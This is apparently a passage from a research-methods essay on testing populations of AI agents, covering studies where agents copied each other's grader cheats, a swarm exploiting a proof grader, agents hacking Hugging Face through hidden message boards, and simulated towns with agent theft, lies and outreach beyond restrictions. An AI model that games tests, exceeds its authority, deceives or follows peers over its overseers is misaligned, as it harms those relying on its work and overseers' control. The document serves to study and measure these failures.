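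A tester can estimate p by showing such a post to a single model, although 25 trials would often fail to distinguish a p of 4% from one of 8%. The test does not estimate k, which depends on the channel and its users. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) replaces k with a graph of which agents read which others, built from message logs. Position in such a graph can matter a great deal. In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a bias planted at the centre of a network had far more influence than one planted at the edge.

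*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between the first occurrence of a prohibited strategy, its spread to other agents, and recovery, when an agent notices what it is doing and stops. An agent that would rarely think of a harmful shortcut itself may still follow one in another agent's plan. Tests like AM-Bench mostly measure first occurrences.

### One planted cheat

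*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* measured copying under controlled conditions. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions forbade getting around the tests and told it to stop and explain if it could not finish. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault, while a cheating agent made its code pass. Agents in teams could also read their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it.

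Only 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when they worked alone. The table shows how often agents in teams cheated as the number of accepted cheats in the record rose. Each figure is based on 78 agents.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna's 44% in the top row probably comes from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

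Most of the increase comes with the first cheat. Banerjee and Moghaddas, however, found that some agents accepted claims about the weather only after several peers had done so. This difference may arise because an agent can run code and see that it passes, but cannot check tomorrow's temperature.

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of Luna agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then read them cheated too. An accepted cheat seems to give readers both permission and a working method, and a rejection removes only the permission. Deleting the cheat from the record might help more, but nobody has tested this.

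How likely a model is to copy a cheat also depends heavily on which model it is. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. According to the study, this ranking of models may not hold elsewhere, because *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

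### Where the comparison with infection fails

The same study built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of them cheated. Across all the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

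Contagion does not explain all of the rise. About 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated in that first round, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of those 21 had probably not seen a cheat. They may have seen honest code fail, which was enough to raise cheating from 0% to 14% in another experiment. Copies of a model that meet the same obstacle can arrive at the same cheat separately.

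A post, such as a file in a shared library, can also keep reaching readers after the agent that wrote it has stopped running, so k grows with time.

More contacts between agents can also reduce spread. In *Corrupting Ties*, a planted bias travelled less far when agents were densely connected, possibly because each agent also read many peers that did not share it.

Finally, p can change as a behaviour becomes more common. If agents adopt a claim only after hearing it from several peers, as in some of Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiments, one believer converts almost nobody. An estimate of R from a single planted case would then look safely low, even though a large enough group of believers could still convert the rest.

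### One hundred agents and 71 conjectures

Google DeepMind researchers ran the experiment from the first section to study how a large group of agents collaborates, not to study cheating. They published the result on 3 September 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web, the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Besides the shared library, they had a public board and private messages. Their instructions said that any attempt to bypass the checks would be detected and earn no credit, but only the automatic grader enforced this.

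In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 conjectures honestly. Then a stuck agent found a flaw in the grader. The fraudulent proofs that exploited it went into the library like any other accepted file, and agents that looked there for good technique worked out how they were made. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted "solutions" to all 34 remaining conjectures.

Nine percent of the agents dismissed the rules and cheated, and another 5% refused at first but cheated later. Another 24% objected, and 62% never noticed. One agent that cheated after first refusing reasoned that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", since its peers had cheated without consequences. Agents also had a reason to hurry, because once one agent submitted an accepted proof of a conjecture, the others could no longer work on it.

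The headline figure of 14% doesn't show how persuasive the cheat was, because only 38 agents noticed it. Of those, 14 cheated and 24 objected. The cheating also ended because there were no conjectures left, so a longer list might have produced more cheating and more objections. Researchers can't estimate R from the final count either. If one agent started the cheating and the other 13 copied, then 14 cheaters led to 13 new ones, an average of just under 1 each. Any outbreak that starts with one case and has ended gives an average below 1, however fast it grew. To estimate R, researchers would have to trace which agents read which files before cheating. They would also need a run without the library to separate copying from independent discovery.

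The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was not a freak result of one run.

### What the objectors achieved

The objectors quickly audited the library, warned others on the board and in private messages, staged a boycott and demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheaters. One confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, filed a bug report and left the experiment. The Indian Express reports that some also proposed fixes to the checks. None of this protected the remaining conjectures. The agents sent their complaints to a feedback address that they thought reached the organisers, but nobody read the messages until the run was over.

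The objectors may also have come too late, because DeepMind's grader had accepted the first fraudulent proofs before anyone could object to them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. After reading the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% cheated if it was labeled "accepted".

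Early warnings worked much better. When a record of six teammates included one unlabelled cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and two with two warnings. In the networks of 256, warnings from the honest agents held cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

DeepMind's researchers argue against cutting off communication to prevent this kind of spread. The objectors could detect the fraud only because they could read the library, and the researchers expect agents without a legitimate channel to set up hidden ones. (They also propose rules and sanctions for agents, which a later section takes up.)

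### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no legitimate channel. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the incident on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

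OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent has to break into a practice program in a specified way. About 30% to 40% of the tasks are accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

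The share of the board's agents that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one agent showed it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. This resembles the jump in copying after a single accepted cheat. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group find a cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

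Part of this may have been obedience rather than imitation. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated them further. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with that agent. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which could explain why they complied. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of success because the results would be useful to the group.

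### How much the attack can prove

The attack is more realistic than the laboratory studies because it had real consequences, but it is much weaker evidence that contact with other agents caused the misconduct. It had no baseline of non-interacting agents, and the investigators could not run one afterwards because about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal model that OpenAI had since locked away. There is also direct evidence of independent discovery, since the agent that founded the main board did not know about a smaller board that agents had set up about five hours earlier.

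The board's growth is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted, and 76 had within six. Many more joined when OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so the later growth reflects how many new agents were launched as well as the appeal of what they read.

Anderson notes that OpenAI had also turned monitoring off for its hacking tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking requests. The same agents might have refused to join if the usual safeguards had been in place.

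The participation rate depends on which agents one counts. The figure of over 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The roughly 700 participants are 58% of the 1,200 agents that ever used the board, but only 3.5% of all agents if OpenAI launched 20,000. As Anderson pointed out, agents probably found the board because they were already trying to cheat. The investigators found most of their transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so they have little evidence about agents that got stuck and did not look for help.

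This selection could also explain why a quarter of DeepMind's agents objected, while Anderson knew of none in the OpenAI group that had tried to report or stop the attack. DeepMind gave its library to all 100 agents, including those not inclined to cheat. The two groups also ran on different models, which is another possible explanation.

The incident somewhat supports DeepMind's argument about hidden channels. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system on which agents had built an earlier board, which erased all their messages. By 8 July, agents in the new tests had built new boards.

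### Self-spreading ideas and a short warning

Laboratory work on self-spreading ideas is more reassuring. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) instructed one of six coding agents to hold a belief and persuade the others of it. A language model rewrote these instructions over several generations, using scores for how well each version spread. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly argued for the belief at the end.

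Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones. The belief that AI systems should free themselves and dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A passion for whales did spread among Haiku agents, which in one run started a project to preserve whale sounds when they were supposed to be writing software.

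In the main arrangement, the first agent could write to all five others, so a belief could reach everyone without any of them passing it on. This tests how persuasive the first agent is, rather than whether R is above 1. In a second arrangement, the first agent could write to only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest. Few agents became infected in that arrangement.

Adding a brief warning about such ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. They add that larger and more capable populations may allow stronger versions to evolve.

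The same warning may not work against cheating. DeepMind's agents and every agent in the experiments with faulty tests had been told not to cheat. Cheating also gets an agent's work accepted, whereas a belief about whales does not help it finish its software. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) studied three-player games in which exploiting others can benefit a player. Agents became more antisocial as they played, and repeating their instructions often made this worse. Anderson describes the spread that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied as easy to mitigate for now, but suggests that this may partly reflect how hard it is to invent ideas as catchy as those that real groups of agents would produce.

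### A bias hidden in a number

A warning also does little good if the agent reading it cannot tell what is influencing it. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tried to pass a preference for an animal along a chain of six agents without anyone naming the animal. They first tested all 1,000 three-digit numbers on Qwen2.5 7B to find those that made it more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite. The number 613, for example, made it more likely to name lions, for no obvious reason. They then instructed the first agent to love such a number and spread this love to the next agent, which talked to the one after it, and so on. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

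Talking about any number could change an agent's favourite animal, so the right comparison is with numbers picked at random. On average, the selected numbers made the first agent name the lion 20 times as often as random numbers did. The ratio was 6.3 for the second agent and 2.1 for the sixth. Nearly all of the ten animals still showed a statistically significant effect at the third agent, but only three did at the sixth.

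Each agent in a chain has only one new reader, so R cannot be above 1. The weakening therefore does not show that such a bias would die out in other networks. Weckbecker and colleagues expect networks where one agent writes to many others to be more vulnerable, but have not tested this.

The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, the conversations were about numbers that had made the model either more accurate ("truthful") or less accurate ("deceitful") on questions about common misconceptions. The third agent answered 73.8% of questions correctly after conversations about the "deceitful" numbers and 74.2% after the "truthful" ones, compared with 78.7% for the model with neutral instructions and no conversation. Most of the drop therefore came with discussing any numbers, and the choice of numbers made a difference of only 0.4 percentage points.

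A filter for harmful content would miss this kind of influence, because the messages contain only enthusiasm for a number. But the link between a number and an animal is specific to a model, so agents running on a different model could pick up the enthusiasm without the bias. Mixing models offers less protection against cheating, since Hu and colleagues found that agents on small open models could induce stronger closed models to cheat too.

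## How to design a test of a population

OpenAI had locked away most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face before anyone could compare them with agents working in isolation. Planning the comparison in advance avoids this problem. A test has five steps: naming the standard and the harm, specifying the population, choosing the comparisons, running each condition many times, and reporting all the outcomes.

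For example, a shop might plan to let 20 agents handle its refund requests, one week at a time. The agents would share a notes file and a message board, and would need a person's approval for any refund above $200.

### Name the standard and the harm

The shop's standard is the approval rule, and the harm is lost money. The tester also has to decide how much harm makes a run a failure, say $5,000 in unapproved refunds over the week. Which of two populations is safer can depend on this threshold, as in the urn example.

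The tester should write this threshold down before the first run. If nothing is wrong, someone who checks 20 independent measures afterwards, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of getting at least one false alarm.

Evaluators should identify failures from a record of what the agents did. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave coding agents a repair task that they could complete only by editing a test file they had been told not to touch. One Gemini agent edited the file and restored it on its next turn. The finished files showed no sign of the edit, but the log of tool calls recorded it.

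### Specify the population

The specification should cover the model versions, instructions, memory, channels, incentives, number of agents, order of turns and stopping rule. It should also include the code that describes the shared state to the agents, because this code alone determined whether some populations synchronised.

*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a small test in which three buyers and three sellers took part in an eight-round auction. Each could send private messages to any participant that accepted them. The prompts explained how to send a message and said that agents could stay silent, but didn't suggest what to use messages for. This matters because sellers that had been told to coordinate would only have been following instructions when they fixed prices.

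The list of channels should include every place where one agent can write and another can read. It is easy to leave out channels that nobody meant to provide, such as the file names the Hugging Face attackers used to write to one another.

Incentives are easy to overlook too. If the shop ranks its agents by how many requests they close, an agent that waits for approval ranks lower, and a test without the ranking would miss the pressure to skip approval.

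### Choose the comparisons

The table shows invented results for the shop. Every condition uses the same refund requests.

| Condition | Runs that fail |
|---|---|
| One agent handles all the requests | 4% |
| One agent, with as much computation as the whole population | 12% |
| 20 agents that cannot see one another's actions | 12% |
| 20 agents with the notes file but no message board | 16% |
| The full population | 40% |

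The full population fails ten times as often as one agent, but this comparison alone doesn't explain why. The population processes far more text, and each extra step is another chance to break the rule. Giving the single agent the same total budget, for instance by letting it recheck its decisions, isolates the effect of the extra work, which here is 8 percentage points.

Splitting the requests among 20 isolated agents adds nothing in this example, but it might in other tasks, because each agent sees only part of the work. These agents are the non-interacting baseline. They need the same instructions, requests and total budget as the full population, and each needs its own copy of the notes file. The tester adds up their refunds afterwards. Interaction accounts for the remaining 28 points, and 24 of them disappear when the tester removes the board.

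Isolated agents also have less to read, so some of those 28 points could come from longer prompts rather than from what the messages contain. A stricter baseline gives each agent messages that the tester recorded in a different run. The agent then reads as much as it would in a live population, but nothing it posts can affect what it reads later.

Removing a channel can also give a misleading result if agents switch to another one, as Anthropic's sellers may have done with their public price board. If the shop's notes file and message board can replace each other, removing either might change little, and the tester would have to remove both to see the effect. With three channels, there are eight combinations to test.

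A comparison is easiest to interpret if only one thing changes. Zhang told some agents that a peer had edited the forbidden file, and varied only whether the peer had been punished. None of the three models edited the file in either version. Zhang's comparison of two sets of tools is harder to interpret because, as Zhang acknowledges, the set that made editing easier also gave the agents other abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol edited the file in two of seven trials when it had the tools that made editing easier and a forged message granting permission.

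Zhang's conditions had only two to seven valid trials for each model. Even if none of seven agents breaks a rule, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of rule-breaking is 35%.

### Run each condition many times

If the shop's tester ran each condition 25 times, the 4% and 12% in the table would be one failed run and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the drop from 40% to 16% without the board would be borderline.

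Adding agents to a run is a poor substitute for adding runs. In the urn example, the correlation ρ between agents multiplied the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, a factor called the design effect. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect was 50.5, so one run gives about as much information about the average violation rate as two independent agents would. Doubling the population to 200 agents still gives the information of about two independent agents, while a second run of 100 gives that of about four. Even a correlation of 0.01, which is hard to notice, halves the information from 100 agents.

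A tester can estimate the correlation from how much the runs differ. If p is the average share of agents that break the rule and s is the standard deviation of that share between runs, then

ρ ≈ [n·s² / (p(1 − p)) − 1] / (n − 1)

Suppose 30% of 100 agents break the rule on average. If the agents were independent, the share would typically vary by about 5 percentage points between runs. If it varies by 20 points instead, the correlation between agents (ρ) is about 0.18, and each run gives about as much information about the average as five independent agents would.

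For the question the shop cares about most, how often a whole week goes wrong, each run is one observation whatever the correlation. If none of N runs fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If 25 runs produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 11% at 95% confidence. If each run represents a week, that would still allow about six failed weeks a year. The tester needs 299 runs without a failure to lower the bound to 1%. A single run without a failure gives a bound of 95%.

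These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but agents can break that assumption. Anderson recounts a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories, using GitHub accounts that other agents had created. If agents in twenty-five runs can communicate across runs, the result may be closer to one large run than to twenty-five independent ones.

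### Report the whole distribution

An average of 30% could mean that three agents in ten break the rule in every run, or that all of them break it in three runs out of ten. The simplest way to tell these cases apart is to publish the final state of every run, for example as a histogram.

The report should describe the worst runs separately, but worse ones can happen. If future weeks resemble the test, each has a 1 in 26 chance of being worse than all 25 test runs, so the shop should expect about two such weeks a year.

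Time to failure is harder to estimate because some runs end before they fail. Suppose one of ten runs fails on day 2, the tester stops two others on day 5 to save money, and one of the remaining seven fails on day 8. Dividing two failures by ten runs gives 20%, but this assumes that the stopped runs would have lasted through day 8. The standard Kaplan–Meier method takes the survival rate among the runs still going at each failure and multiplies these rates. Here that gives 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%, so the estimated failure rate by day 8 is 23%.

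To measure how much the results depend on the starting state, the tester begins some runs with an empty notes file and others with notes that already recommend ways around the rule. This matters because agents in a real deployment will usually start with notes from earlier work.

A test of recovery needs a disturbance that starts and stops at fixed times, such as a few committed agents that join for one day. Each disturbed run should be paired with an undisturbed run that has the same starting state. The tester reports how the difference between the paired runs changes over time and in what share of pairs it disappears. The average difference alone can hide failures to recover, as it did with the security monitors.

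The tester should also vary the group size, including the size planned for deployment, because some biases in the naming game appeared or reversed only above a certain size. For a mixed population, the tester should vary the number of agents running each model to see whether the outcome shifts gradually or jumps when one more agent switches models.

### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) tested populations for much longer than most experiments do. Each simulated town had ten agents, who lived there for 15 days with jobs, persistent memories and more than 120 tools. They had to earn energy to stay alive and could pass laws with 70% of the vote. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, although the agents had tools for all three. Four towns each used a different model, and a fifth mixed all four.

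The table combines the crime totals from Emergence AI's announcement, *Emergence World*, with the deceptions that the researchers confirmed against the towns' records.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

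A count of violations is hard to interpret without knowing how long the agents were active and what work they got done. Gemini's and Grok's towns both had about 46 crimes a day, but Gemini's total was nearly four times as high because Grok's agents were all dead after about four days. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes because they did little of anything, including what they needed to do to survive, and they died within a week.

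The choice of standard matters just as much. Claude's town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told the others that it had no credits left and would shut down, while the ledger showed that it still had some. (The 18 leave out 11 more deceptions that belonged to experiments the agents were running on one another.)

An AI classifier flagged 28 deceptions in the mixed town, but when Akkil and colleagues checked them against the records, they confirmed only 12. Some of the others were true reports of theft and arson. Agents in Grok's town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the researchers could confirm only two bought votes across all five towns. A tester who relied on the classifier, or who counted offers as completed deals, would have greatly overstated the misconduct.

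The number of runs is a bigger problem. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" and present one representative run of each. They write that the numbers varied but each town's overall behaviour was consistent. This is reasonable evidence for the largest contrasts. Five Claude runs in which all the agents survived and five Grok runs in which all died, for example, would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the models did not differ. But a handful of runs is weak evidence about how often a Claude town goes wrong, because even five runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of 45%.

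The evidence for the claims about the mixed town is much weaker. Emergence AI reports that Claude agents that were peaceful among themselves took up intimidation and theft when they lived with other models, and concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. By the paper's count, the two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions. One agent committed all three, possibly in a single episode in a single run. That agent also lived in a town where others were stealing, burning buildings and dying, so it may have been reacting to hardship rather than copying its peers. Testing ten Claude agents under the same shortages and attacks would help to separate these explanations.

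Violations made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them, but the Grok town died out after four days, while the mixed town ran for 15. A fair comparison would use the same days in both. Agents running the same model also varied. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, a much wider range than the difference between Gemini's average there (4.2%) and in its own town (5.3%).

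Even the total number of crimes in the mixed town is uncertain. The announcement gives 352, and the paper's breakdown by agent gives 237. The two figures may come from different runs or count different acts.

None of the five conditions includes a single agent living alone, a group of isolated agents, or a town with one channel removed. GPT-5-mini's collapse may not have been collective, since an agent that forgets to earn energy would also die if it lived alone. Running a single agent would have taken little compute and could have tested this.

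Akkil and colleagues say that their results illustrate what the platform can reveal and are not causal claims or a ranking of models, but others were less cautious. A Fortune headline (Angelo, 2026) called Claude "the safest". Emergence AI's chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Verdict that no amount of safeguards in the models would keep such systems predictable. He argued for a separate layer based on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to rule out forbidden actions. The experiment did not compare safeguards, and no town had such a layer.

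Emergence AI builds agents and orchestration systems for businesses, so it could profit if customers decide that a well-behaved model is not enough. This doesn't make its data wrong, but it is a reason for a group with no financial stake in the result to replicate the work. The company says it has released the prompts, configurations and logs, which others can check.

### The second Emergence World

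In September 2026 the company published a larger experiment. Inc. Russia describes eight towns of ten agents. Seven towns each ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth mixed models. This time the researchers staged attacks. Between days 4 and 7, they sent the agents messages with malicious links or instructions. On day 10 they showed all the agents a forged memo claiming that human lawmakers were about to shut down advanced AI systems, including their town.

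In all seven towns that lasted long enough to receive the messages, agents recognised the threat and warned one another. Some agents still interacted with the malicious content or saved it to memory, and one agent tried the link again about 46 hours after the attack had ended. No town's agents checked the memo before acting on it. Agents in the DeepSeek town published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, while those in the Claude town took two days.

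Staging attacks at known times improves on the May study because researchers can measure recovery. But every town got the attacks in the same order, so the response to the memo may depend on what the agents had learned from the malicious links. Changing the order between runs would solve this. The mixed town also ran for 21 days, while most others ran for 16, so their totals are hard to compare.

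Agents in the Claude town contacted people outside the simulation without being instructed to, got replies from four of them, and persisted through four rounds of restrictions. This finding is important even without repetition, because a single run is enough to prove that this can happen, though it gives almost no information about how often it would.

Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports the researchers' conclusion that agents adapt over time as they interact. But an agent that runs alone for 16 days also accumulates memories, which could change its behaviour without any interaction. Separating the effects of interaction from those of accumulated memory would require a comparison with isolated agents that run for just as long.

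### Cost and cheaper substitutes

Inc. Russia reports that the September experiment used more than 850,000 model calls and nearly 50 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 6 billion tokens per town. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, one run of each town would cost $50,000, and 25 runs of each would cost $1.25 million. Few testers can afford that, so long, realistic experiments tend to have few runs.

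Lookup tables of a model's answers, strategies that a model writes as code, and forecasts from logs, all described in earlier sections, cost much less than live runs. A tester can use them to search thousands of combinations of group size, starting state and model mix, then spend the budget for live runs on the combinations that look most dangerous. Running a few that look safe is also worthwhile, because a simulation contains only the responses that someone thought to measure.

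Another way to save money is to restart runs from an intermediate stage, which engineers call splitting. Suppose the shop's population fails only after its agents begin to post ways around the approval rule. If 10% of runs reach that stage, and 10% of continuations from it end in failure, the overall failure rate is about 1%. The tester can save the state of each run that reaches the stage and continue it several times, which produces failures far sooner than starting new runs would. Continuations of the same run share a history, so ten continuations of one run provide less information than one continuation of each of ten runs. The method also misses failures that skip the intermediate stage.

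Realistic tests are harder to repeat. Emergence World connected its agents to live news, New York weather and the internet, so a town that runs next month will encounter different events. Akkil and colleagues gave their five towns the same news and weather schedules, and the platform can switch live sources off. The shop could use recorded requests for most runs and live ones for a few. If the results of the live runs fall well outside the range of the recorded ones, the recorded test is missing something that affects the results.

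### Watching a population in the field

An observer can also study a population that nobody built as a test. In Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer follows the AI Village, a project that began by giving four agents a shared goal, their own computers and a group chat. Such close observation can reveal failures that no tester would have thought to include. But nobody can read everything from a population as large as Moltbook's, so an observer there needs measurements.

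Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, built an instrument that sampled Moltbook on a fixed schedule in April and May 2026. Each sample had up to 750 posts from three age groups: under two hours old, three to eight hours, and 12 to 24 hours. The software kept each title and the first 300 characters of the text, and a language model turned these into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. If ē(t) is the average embedding of sample t, the drift since the previous sample is

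D(t) = 1 − cos(ē(t), ē(t−1))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two averages. Drift is 0 if they point in the same direction, and it grows as the content changes. A separate measure, the average similarity between pairs of posts, indicates how uniform each sample is. The two complement each other, because the average could stay still while the population split into two camps that moved in opposite directions.

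Kopteva fixed the schedule, measurements and controls before the observations began. One control shuffled the sample times. Successive samples used more similar words than samples paired after shuffling, so the population's language had some continuity. Much of the similarity in content faded within several hours, though a weaker resemblance lasted longer. About four months of data showed no strong weekly cycle. Several other patterns looked convincing but failed their controls, which is a good reason to choose controls in advance.

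Field data of this kind covers a real population over months, with a mixture of models and instructions that laboratory researchers would be unlikely to think of. It can also help them design tests. For example, if the data shows that content changes within hours, a monitor that samples once a day will miss most of the changes.

But Kopteva could not control which agents were on Moltbook, what instructions they had or what they read. The average could drift because agents influenced one another, because different agents were posting, or because they all reacted to the same news. Drift also doesn't measure misalignment. A harmless change of topic would raise it, while five posts in which agents planned an attack would barely move the average of 750 posts. The average would also leave out private messages.

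Moltbook is also a single run. Two months of samples describe that run in detail, but they cannot show how differently the same agents might have behaved from a different starting point.

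## Tracing a collective decision to the messages behind it

When a population does something wrong, there may be no single message to blame, even if its owner has a complete log to search. Suppose one of the shop's agents reads two posts on the message board and then pays a $600 refund without asking a person.

In one version of the story, two colleagues have each posted that the manager has suspended the approval rule for the week. Either post alone is enough to persuade the agent to pay, so if the owner deletes one and asks the agent to decide again, it still pays.

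In another version, the agent needs both posts to make the payment. One claims that store credit does not count as a refund, and the other mentions that this customer would like store credit. Deleting either one prevents the payment.

The usual test for a cause is that the outcome would not have happened without it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies this test to a forest fire with two causes. If either cause is enough to start the fire, neither passes the test alone, but the two together do. If the fire needs both, each passes alone.

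Software that looks for the culprit in a failed run usually has to name just one. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for such software, blames the agent that acted at the earliest step after which the run can no longer succeed. By that rule, the shop should blame the author of the earlier post if either post alone was enough, and the author of the later post if the agent needed both. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps in a run can meet its test for a decisive error, and takes the earliest by convention.

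### Support, necessity and sufficiency

Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, proposes a method that looks for groups of messages instead. Collective Dependence Analysis (CDA) starts from the probabilities that a model gives to two possible answers, such as "pay" and "ask for approval". If the agent sees the set of messages S, and these probabilities are q_a and q_b, then

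g(S) = log₂(q_a / q_b)

This number, the log-odds, is 0 if both answers are equally likely, and each extra point doubles the odds of paying. CDA cuts it off at 0 and 4 to get the support for the action:

h(S) = max(0, min(g(S), 4))

The agent's instructions stay in the prompt throughout, and only the messages change. If M is the full set of messages, each message i has two scores:

necessity of i = h(M) − h(M without i)

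sufficiency of i = h(i alone) − h(no messages)

The table applies this to the two versions of the refund, with invented probabilities.

| Posts the agent reads | Either is enough: chance of paying | Support | Both are needed: chance of paying | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6% | 0 | 6% | 0 |
| One | 89% | 3 | 20% | 0 |
| Both | 94% | 4 | 94% | 4 |

If either post is enough, each has a necessity of 4 − 3 = 1 and a sufficiency of 3 − 0 = 3. If the agent needs both, each has a necessity of 4 and a sufficiency of 0. Chidichimo calls messages "redundant" if they can replace one another and "joint" if they work only in combination.

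CDA counts a removal as effective if it takes away at least 70% of the support the messages added, which here means at least 2.8 points. The owner therefore has to remove both redundant posts, but only one of the joint posts. In mixed cases, where message A works only with B or C, removing A is enough.

The cut-off at 0 hides some influence. A single joint post raises the chance of paying from 6% to 20%, but its sufficiency is 0 because paying is still the less likely answer.

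Testing every combination of messages is impossible in a long conversation, since 30 messages have more than a billion subsets. CDA first scores each message separately, then runs two searches. One starts with all the messages removed and puts each back unless that would restore too much support. Removing the messages still left out should prevent the action. The other search adds messages until most of the support has returned, then drops any it doesn't need. CDA uses the results to shortlist up to eight messages and tests every combination of them, at most 256, while leaving the rest of the conversation in place. For 30 messages, the whole procedure took about 125 model evaluations on average.

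A lower score does not prove that the agent will behave differently, so Chidichimo reran the deciding agent, usually 20 times, without the messages CDA had selected.

### Constructed and unscripted conversations

In the main test, Chidichimo generated 2,520 conversations with planted messages that supported a prohibited action, such as disabling backups. The deciding agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B. In 1,670 of the conversations, the agent favoured the prohibited action and the messages had increased its support for that action. In these conversations, removing the messages CDA selected lowered the violation rate from 93% to 6%, while removing the same number of messages at random lowered it to 88%. Removing only the message with the highest necessity lowered it to 45%.

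Redundant messages account for much of the gap between 6% and 45%. When two messages were interchangeable, removing the most necessary one left violations at 81%, and with three interchangeable messages, violations were at 99% after the removal.

The 93% figure covers only conversations in which the planted messages had worked, and they often did not work. Most conversations with three joint messages did not qualify because the model rarely combined the three facts. Across all 2,520 conversations, violations fell from 64% to 6%.

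Planted messages also cannot show how often redundancy occurs naturally, so Chidichimo had Llama agents write their own while deploying software under a rule that audit logging must stay on. The agents turned logging off in 503 of 2,400 decisions, most often when they had an incentive to. CDA could analyse 485 of these violations and classed 61% as redundant, 17% as mixed, 17% as depending on a single message and 5% as joint.

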